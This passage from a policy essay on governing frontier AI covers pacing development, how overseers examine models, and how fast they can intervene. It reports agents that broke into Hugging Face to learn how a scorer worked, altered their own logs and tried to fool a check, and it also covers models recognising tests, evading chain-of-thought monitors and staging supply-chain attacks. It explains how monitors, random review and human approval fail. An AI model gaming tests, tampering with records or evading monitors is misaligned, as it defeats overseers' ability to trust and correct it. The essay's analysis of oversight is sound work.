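- seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify it.

Companies need the government's help to coordinate because competitors that jointly delay products could break antitrust law. Lawfare describes a leading developer that expects it would slow or pause development if its rivals verifiably did the same, and argues that clearer legal protection would make such cooperation easier.

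On 30 November Amodei followed this with principles for a law. Whenever companies began to train a frontier model or use it internally, they would have to assess its risks. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would leave suspensions to a federal judge. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators would also hold back models whose abilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei has not proposed values for those thresholds.

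His most distinctive proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. The wait would give people time to study the model, and a qualified agency could extend it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable". He believes that developers can build AI safely if they take enough care, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate. If he is right, slower development would still end with a system that nobody can control.

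*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development. But it raises the opposite worry, that fear of self-improvement could lead governments to obstruct the ordinary use of AI in research, including medicine. A waiting period partly addresses this worry because it delays only one use of a new model.

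### Rivalry between states

A state that limits its own developers may lose its lead to another state. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares developers to players in a game who each do better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that a company loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals if it holds back. American law could remove that pressure among American companies, but not between the United States and China.

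Amodei hopes that slowing down might gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. But American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to his November essay as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If only democracies slowed down, they could lose that lead before gaining the time he wants.

Amodei's answer is to keep China from catching up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft of models. These could lengthen the lead over China, but they also make China less likely to cooperate. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to "exclude China" from global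 AI governance. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Supporters of a halt reply that the winner of a race to superintelligence may gain nothing. Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to whoever built them. If both governments believed this, each would prefer that neither built such a system, and would race only if it expected the other to cheat. A treaty could then hold as long as each side could check on the other, probably by tracking chips. However, both governments may also believe that AI just short of superintelligence would give them a military advantage. Each would then want to get as close to superintelligence as possible.

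The two governments have at least begun to talk. Reuters reported that after Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but neither limits AI training. A hotline could still be valuable if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese government system and Beijing had to decide whether it was under attack.

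The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and develop ways to verify them. This is much less than a treaty, but both governments would need verification before they could agree to a limit, and it takes time to develop.

On 21 September, 22 countries also adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. It indicated that the world needs an independent supervisory body, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres highlighted a call for states to explore an institution that could verify compliance and bring governments together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

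### Do limits serve the companies already in front?

Critics point out that some of the most prominent calls for restraint come from companies leading the field. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accuses him of using safety to restrict open-weight competitors.

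Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to check his claims, but it does not make them false. Aguirre and MIRI sell no frontier models, and they want stricter limits than he does. Amodei's proposed law would also exempt smaller companies, and the waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, because rivals could catch up while it could not use its newest model for most research on the next one. Open-weight developers have a better complaint, because they cannot recall a model once they publish its parameters. A regulator might therefore block their release of a model that it would let another company host.

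An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy magazine, warns of "performative restraint", in which companies announce voluntary safeguards but still decide for themselves how fast to develop AI. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing powerful AI systems, but no pause followed.

Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. But Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic still decides when to resume. This is a good objection to voluntary pacing, and it strengthens the case for a legal limit that companies cannot lift themselves.

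### How likely is an irreversible loss?

Some critics think talk of lost control misdescribes what happened at OpenAI. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* calls the agents' behaviour "obedience, not rebellion", because the agents broke out to do an assigned task better. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the panel of treating a company's failure as a technical mystery. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may end up supplying OpenAI's defence.

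These criticisms matter for deciding who is to blame, but they are less reassuring about the danger. An agent that takes over computers to complete its assigned task can be as hard to stop as one with aims of its own. There may also be a technical problem even where management was careless, and careless management is itself one way people could lose control.

Still, none of the incidents in June and July came close to being irreversible. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People might eventually repair even that damage. A loss would be permanent only if the system also survived every shutdown attempt and kept people from regaining control by other means.

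Supporters of limits do not need to show that this is likely. Aguirre's argument is that people who wait can still have the benefits later, while people who rush may lose them for good. A rough calculation shows how much waiting would have to reduce the danger. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next $N$ years. A delay of $d$ years gives up $d$ years of benefits, and an irreversible loss gives up all of them. If the delay lowers the probability of that loss by $r$, waiting is worthwhile roughly when

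$$r > \frac{d}{N}$$

Over a century, a two-year slowdown would have to lower the probability of disaster by more than 2 percentage points to be worthwhile, and a 50-year halt by more than 50. If Aguirre's narrower tools supplied 80% of the benefits during the halt, it would have to lower the probability by only about 10 points. Counting the lives lost in a disaster strengthens the case for waiting, but the chance that a rival would not wait weakens it.

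The case for waiting depends on how much it would reduce the danger, which may be very little even if the danger is large. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling agents. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of such lessons. Researchers could still study those models if new training stopped, but nobody knows whether what they learned would apply to much more capable ones.

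## Can an overseer find out what a system is doing?

A licensing examiner, a private auditor, a judge and a treaty inspector would each have to learn things about an AI system that its developer may not want to share or may not know. Three kinds of opacity can stop them. The developer may keep the facts secret, hand over complete records that nobody can interpret, or give full access to a model that behaves differently when tested. Compulsory disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, but it doesn't make records intelligible or show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

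### Secrecy, complexity and behaviour that changes under test

Some American courts use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It is a fairly simple statistical model that predicts barely better than untrained volunteers. Anyone with statistical training could assess it, but its maker treats the method as a trade secret. A court or legislature could order the company to disclose it.

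*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) treats such sentencing tools as the simplest of six cases of AI governance. The others are American regulation of medical devices, the EU's AI Act, nuclear inspection as a model for AI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost orders the cases by how far the systems' abilities exceed those of their overseers, except for nuclear inspection, which serves only as an analogy. Disclosure is enough for COMPAS, but Rost finds that it becomes inadequate as the gap in ability grows.

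Complexity already makes AI hard to oversee in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Its reviewers can understand any one of them but struggle to keep up with them all, and the agency has cut its workforce by about 15%. It can review the riskiest devices first, but as Rost points out, the rest then go unreviewed. More staff and better software would help the agency a good deal, but they would help less with a frontier model, because its behaviour comes from billions of parameters that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

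Knowledge about an agent is also divided. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while customers know the use but may never hear of the weaknesses. The developer of the agent in the Lyon shop might know that the model sometimes alters a test to make it pass, while the shop knows that the tests protect its payment code, so neither can see the danger alone. A duty to share information would fix the part of this problem that comes from secrecy, but some risks appear only when a system's parts work together.

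Rost calls the third problem adversarial opacity, and cites research in which frontier models detected safety tests with close to 80% accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. An examiner with access to every parameter and training log might still not know what such a model would do in ordinary use. Possible solutions are tests that a model cannot distinguish from real work, records of its real work, or a reliable way to read what happens inside it.

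Rost's evidence for the overall pattern is thin. Rost alone rated each case on six criteria, such as accountability and legitimacy, using a framework Rost devised. In these ratings, voluntary commitments were strained or failing on all six criteria, AISI on four, the AI Act and the sentencing tools on three each, and medical devices on only one. The most capable systems in the sample also have the weakest institutions, so the ratings cannot show whether capability or weak institutions cause the problems. Without the voluntary commitments, little of the pattern remains. Rost presents it as a hypothesis for others to test. The argument about disclosure is stronger than the ratings, because a company cannot disclose how its model behaves in conditions that nobody has observed.

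### What an examiner learns at each level of access

| Access | What an examiner can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the model responds to the inputs the examiner thought of | Rare behaviour, and abilities the model does not reveal when asked |
| Logs and chains of thought | What agents did in use, and often the reasons they wrote down | Actions nobody recorded and reasoning the model never wrote |
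| Model internals | Suppressed abilities, and signals associated with deception | The meaning of most of the internal activity |
| Training data and records | What the model could have learned, and which behaviour training rewarded | What the model actually learned |

Queries provide evidence about the actual system, work for any kind of model and are easy to repeat, which is why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends them as the minimum an auditor needs. The paper also describes the results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but that is too strong for a model that can recognise a test.

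In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued early on that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. They wanted auditors to have access to the model's inner workings, including its parameters and its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. This access helps auditors attack the model more effectively, study how it reaches an answer, and retrain it to see which abilities emerge. They also wanted auditors to have surrounding information, such as the model's code, its training data and the developer's own test results, to help them decide what to test. Finally, they asked auditors to publish what access they had, since finding no problems through queries alone means much less than finding none in a full examination.

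Later work supports them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-authored, cites experiments in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that queries had missed entirely. Anthropic researchers made a more direct comparison in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment covered only one model with one planted fault, but regulators need comparisons of this kind.

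Chains of thought help an examiner distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to, but ordinary customers often cannot read them. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic's interface could return the text but left it out by default for its Fable and Mythos models. A state that inspected the Lyon shop might therefore find no raw chain of thought there and have to go to the developer.

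By examining training data, an overseer can learn, for instance, how much material on dangerous pathogens got past a developer's filters. Charnock and colleagues describe disclosure ranging from a list of excluded topics to a full breakdown of the data that examiners can search. Fuller disclosure could expose trade secrets, and access to the model's internals could help a thief copy it. A restricted interface to the developer's servers can reduce both risks, as can on-site examination, which some supporters of public inspection propose.

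Documents alone can also be informative. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that were left out of the public report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark where this private evidence affected its conclusions, so that readers at least know which ones they cannot check.

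Examiners also need time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance based on access and time. At the lowest, auditors take between a few weeks and a few months and rely mainly on queries and chains of thought. The next level takes months and adds staff interviews, extensive internal documents and some continuous monitoring. METR's work at Anthropic from August to October looks closest to this second level. The highest level requires continuous verification by auditors who understand the company's systems and hardware and look for active deception. The proposal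 calls this level "treaty-grade", and a treaty limiting development would probably need it.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion is the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn about a real incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice to study more data.

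For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. METR also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. It also could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to ask for each dataset.

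A team of three could not have read all these transcripts. Models process text in tokens, pieces of roughly three-quarters of a word, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one transcript and more than 30 working years to read all 1,300.

The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. The agents were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and one failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been plainly malicious. The analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model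 lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

Agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, so some of the evidence was unreliable. The alterations METR found were small and obvious tests, and better ones would have been harder to find. An inspector who obtains an agent's logs by court order should not assume that the agent has not altered them.

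The investigators found a good way to check whether their data was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of that selection, it supplied nearly 1,200 chosen by a simpler rule, some of which they already had. They then took 100 random messages from the board and looked in their dataset for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the dataset included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so the dataset recorded only a little over 90% of the activity itself. The messages also came from OpenAI, so the check was not fully independent, but it would have exposed a careless or heavily biased selection.

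OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 quotations from the raw chains of thought in the public report, whereas the private report had more than 100. METR states that it mentioned every redaction important to its conclusions. It took no payment beyond the computing credit. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

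The outsiders established that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that many knew the attack was outside their task. They also found that the agents were trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never switched on. The outsiders did not examine how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, because the agreed scope excluded those questions. A regulator deciding whether to suspend a licence would need answers to all three.

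More time and access would help, though some practitioners doubt that a small team can ever keep up. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says of METR's later team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their capacity reading what the company produces. This is a fair reason not to treat their findings as complete, but a weaker argument against having the team, since even a few people can follow up the most serious signs.

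### How long chains of thought will stay readable

The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote down their plans and did not seem to disguise their reasoning, even while they altered the record of their actions. OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. So for now, a system's written reasoning is one of the most useful things an overseer can read.

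Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for relying on it:

- the model must need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks;
- people must be able to read the text;
- the text must reflect the computation that produced the answer;
- a monitor must notice the harmful parts;
- reading the text must reveal more than watching the model's actions does.

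Models are slowly becoming less dependent on written reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested models on more than 30,000 questions without allowing any written reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person a little over three minutes. The length of task that models can complete half the time this way had doubled roughly every year for six years. The paper's median forecast is more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030, with wide uncertainty. A long break-in would take far more reasoning than those limits allow, so an agent would still have to do most of its planning in writing.

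GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, may have made that forecast out of date. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as admitting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and stating that Astra can do far more tasks without any chain of thought. Press reports attribute this to a design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. The trade news site Forkast reports that Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, has warned that scaling up such designs could end chain-of-thought monitoring.

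Other developers report milder versions of the problem. Google DeepMind says its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than earlier ones, but that its chain of thought is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos models. In a recent report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language translations next to the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers could not follow the original.

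A readable chain of thought can still be wrong. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, and Reed and colleagues warn that its explanation need not be true. This matters less to an overseer than it may seem, because a text that leaves out half of the model's reasoning may still mention a plan to steal a password. An accurate text, meanwhile, may be too strange for a monitor to follow. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore treats the truth of the text and its usefulness to a monitor as separate claims, and a company needs evidence for each.

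It would be worse if a system deliberately concealed what it was doing. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers had instructed them to. It saw no sign that the models were hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that the risk of evasion is largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Being able to evade a monitor also doesn't mean that a model will tend to do so, and OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

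Developers can accidentally make a model more likely to conceal what it is doing. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while behaving just as badly. Regulators could add to the problem if they punished companies for every alarming sentence in a log, because companies would then have a reason to train their models not to write such sentences.

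Outsiders cannot yet follow the trend well. Davies and Bearman recommend one published indicator for each of their five conditions, and found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five. Each indicator has been reported by at least one of the three, so reporting all five looks feasible. But the companies use different tests, which makes their figures hard to compare, and few outsiders have the raw text needed to check them. OpenAI released Astra after disclosing that it was harder to monitor, so embarrassment alone may not stop the decline in monitorability.

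### Models that recognise tests

Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs that Astra knew it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning at length. The true share may be higher, because testers can count only the cases that leave a trace. Knowing about the test may not change how a model behaves, but it makes good results harder to interpret.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. The score alone cannot show whether Astra is better behaved or better at spotting this sort of test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and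 that readers should consider it together with the findings on test recognition.

In AISI's simulations, however, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people install. According to Forkast, the model wrote malicious code, created fake identities and pushed malware into code repositories. A regulator who had seen only OpenAI's test would not have known about these attacks.

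Even without test recognition, a perfect score proves less than it seems to. If a model breaks a rule in none of $n$ independent trials, an examiner can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate $p$ satisfies roughly

$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a million runs would produce 10,000 failures, and OpenAI's records cover billions of runs. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in actual use.

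Tests can also make models look worse than they are. In 2025 AISI said that many studies of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's wishes, "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In one well-known case, Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly adjusted a fictional scenario until models resorted to blackmail. Defenders of such work say extreme scenarios reveal what a model could do, even if they don't show how often it would. Both sides have a point, and better controls would help with exaggerated results as well as falsely reassuring ones. Examiners can compare how a model behaves on realistic tasks and on obvious tests, and compare both with records of real work.

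### What interpretability can certify

Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model to learn what it is computing. If they could read it reliably, an examiner would depend much less on what a model writes or how it behaves in a test. They have had some success. Charnock and colleagues cite tools that find internal patterns associated with honesty and lying, and such tools also helped the teams looking for the hidden objective at Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent its recognition of tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This suggests that a little of its good behaviour depended on knowing it was being tested. Querying the model could not have shown this so directly.

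Interpretability methods can provide evidence that a system has a problem, but they cannot yet certify that it has none. Researchers understand only part of the activity in a large model, so they may find nothing wrong just because they searched for the wrong pattern. Rost contrasts AI examiners with nuclear inspectors, who can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the thing they inspect. AI examiners can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. For now, a regulator could reasonably block a model's release because of interpretability evidence, but should not make such evidence the main reason for approving a release.

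### What would show that an outsider knows enough

How much an overseer must know depends on the decision. An official deciding whether to halt an agent needs to know whether it is attacking someone's computers, but can find out why later. Licensing a model requires some confidence about what it will do next year in situations nobody has tested.

A blind trial could test whether outsiders know enough to detect misbehaviour. A neutral body would plant known faults in a developer's models and among the records of its agents' ordinary work. Some of the agents would have written no chain of thought, and some would have altered their logs. An outside team with fixed access and a fixed deadline would then search for the faults without knowing how many there were. If the team found all of 60 planted faults, it could be 95% confident that it would miss less than about 5% of similar faults. The organisers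 would also have to count false alarms, since a team could find every fault by flagging everything. Repeating the trial with teams at different levels of access would show which level a law needs to guarantee.

Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise on their own, so the licensing official would also need evidence from a harder test. Before a developer deployed a new model, the outside team would publish a forecast of how often and in what ways the model's agents would exceed their limits. Six months later, a different team would check the forecast against complete records of the agents' actions. If such forecasts held for several models in a row, including at least one that could tell when it was being tested, a state would have good grounds for relying on outside examiners. If the forecasts failed, the state would know that its examiners could not yet vouch for a model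 in advance, even though they could explain incidents afterwards.

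## Can anyone intervene in time?

An overseer who understands a system can still be too late to stop it. Someone has to detect the problem, report it to a person with authority, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Intervention is useful only if

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{report}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

where $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the system's first wrong action to serious harm.

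In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people can in principle correct a machine, but it may act so fast that their correction comes much too late. A driver who sees a wall may hit it before he can brake. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it had better be sure it has the purpose they really want.

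Because the four times add up, a developer gains little by shortening one if another is much longer. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November, that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It could have saved OpenAI several days when the company was shutting down models in July. But the break-in at Hugging Face was over before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to stop.

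### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents. Each takes 10 consequential actions an hour, such as changing a program or sending a message, and a person needs 30 seconds to review one. Every hour, the agents take 300,000 actions, which take 2,500 hours to review, so 2,500 people must be working at any moment to review them all. To cover nights and weekends with staff who work 40 hours a week, the company would need about 10,500 reviewers.

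Reviewing a random 1% of actions needs only 25 people at a time. If an agent takes 100 wrong actions in one episode, the chance that reviewers see at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

This assumes they recognise every wrong action they see. If they recognise half, the chance falls to 39%. They would have a 1% chance of seeing a disastrous action that happens once, such as the deletion of a database.

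With a 3% sample and 75 reviewers, the company would have a 95% chance of seeing part of the episode. But at 10 actions an hour the episode lasts 10 hours, and the reviewers might see only the end of it. For a 95% chance of seeing a wrong action within the first hour, the company would have to sample about 26% of all actions, which would take about 650 reviewers. Random review therefore takes far more staff to stop agents from misbehaving than to learn that they misbehave.

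### What automated monitors change

Software can check every action, so people only need to investigate the alarms. Suppose 3 of the 300,000 actions each hour are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The monitor would raise about 300 false alarms an hour and about 3 real ones. If each takes 10 minutes to investigate, about 50 people could handle them all. However, about 99% of the alarms would be false, and people who keep finding nothing tend to dismiss the next alarm.

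The company could instead let the monitor pause an agent immediately and have a person investigate afterwards. If $p$ is the probability that an alarm is real, $H$ the harm a pause would prevent and $C$ the cost of pausing, an automatic pause is worthwhile when

$$pH > C$$

In this example $p$ is just under 1%, so the harm would have to be about 110 times the loss from a pause to justify one. Pausing one research agent for 10 minutes disrupts so little that it easily passes this test. Stopping the software that schedules a hospital's operations might not, so a person should probably decide.

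Monitors can also fail together. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would jointly miss 1% if their errors were independent, but up to 10% if their errors overlapped. Many monitors are themselves AI models, sometimes from the same family as the agent they watch. Such a monitor may accept the same bad justification as the agent, or the same hidden instruction may fool both. Using a model from another developer helps, though perhaps not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Simple checks without an AI model, such as a block on connections to unlisted addresses, probably share fewer of an agent's errors.

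Developers quickly tightened their sandboxes after the summer's incidents. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with their models' capabilities. No one can intervene until the loss of control is detected, so a faster off-switch does not make up for poor monitoring.

### Why human approval weakens

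Many agents ask for permission before taking a risky step, which in principle lets a person intervene before any harm occurs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing these requests weakens the abilities it requires. Users get one request after another and stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers have also taken shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan to show what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. The employee in Lyon, relying on a passed test, might approve a bad repair by an agent that had altered the test.

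Supervisors may also lose the skills they need to take over. The more a system can do by itself, the less its operator practices, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case that needs a human. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and her co-authors add a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approval, and tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could teach agents to write summaries that discourage careful review.

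The evidence for these claims varies. Research on operators who lose track of an automated system goes back decades, but much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite about coding agents comes from users' own accounts. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, which has little bearing on supervising an agent. Sceptics expect people to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that someone using a search engine judges a result, whereas someone using an agent authorises a step in a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt.

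An operator can measure the problem by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. It can also check whether reviewers spend less and less time on each request while approving just as many. The paper's remedies include breaks, rotation, grouping related actions for review, and asking reviewers for their own view before they see the agent's proposal. Several of these would slow decisions. Human approval therefore works better for actions that can wait, such as releasing new code, than for responding to a break-in already under way.

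The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires that humans be able to intervene in high-risk systems and override them. These duties do not apply until December 2027, and an agent does not automatically count as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the Act's intermittent oversight also leaves regulators without suitable tools to intervene in what agents do.

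### The flash crash of 2010

Financial regulators faced a similar problem when computers took over much of stock market trading. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. According to the official investigation, high-speed traders' programs then rapidly traded contracts with one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

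At 2.45 p.m. the futures exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, without anyone needing to understand the crash first. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The pause did not cover individual shares on other exchanges, and some of those shares briefly traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

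A state can have a working emergency stop years before it can reliably reconstruct what happened. Regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares in June 2010, but they took nearly five months to publish a full explanation of the crash. In 2012 they ordered the industry to build a single audit trail of orders and trades. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020, and regulators did not expect full compliance until 2024. In 2015, prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash through deceptive orders.

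Firms need good internal controls even when the whole market has automatic stops. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. Staff trying to fix the problem then removed the new code from the servers where it was working, which made the losses worse. Market-wide stops can also backfire. China introduced them in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after investors appeared to rush to sell before the next halt.

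The analogy fails because an exchange can watch prices, see every order and cancel bad trades. AI agents act across thousands of separate networks, no single number shows that they are misbehaving, and nobody can undo the theft of a file. OpenAI's agents also took over infrastructure and altered records of their actions, whereas the trading programs of 2010 did not interfere with the exchange's controls.

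The comparison works better inside one developer, because an agent has to ask the developer's servers for each new piece of model output. Control Room relies on this. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job gets an identifier, which the servers check before supplying output. The servers refuse further requests once someone cancels the identifier, and they refuse all requests if Control Room itself fails. Cancellation can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because permissions are stored temporarily, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and has not disclosed how many false alerts have stopped jobs.

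### The American practices for control incidents

In their incident practices of 16 October 2026, the American standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) define a control incident broadly. The limits that the agent breaches may be implicit, and the action need not involve hacking. Examples include unauthorised payments, contact with outsiders and the movement of physical machinery. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

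If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, the document treats the agent's action as instructed rather than as primarily a control incident. This distinction helps investigators, but a responder often cannot tell at first why an agent is misbehaving. The responder should pause the agent whatever the cause and classify the event later.

The ten practices fall into five stages:

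| Stage | What operators should do | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit agents' access, agree responses in advance, build ways to stop agents quickly, run drills | Speeds up decisions and action, and limits harm |
| Detect | Watch the model, its scaffold, the host machine and the network; plant decoys that only a straying agent would touch | Speeds up detection |
| Respond | End affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, cancel credentials, preserve evidence | Speeds up action |
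| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies, replay the incident to test the new controls | Makes a repeat less likely |
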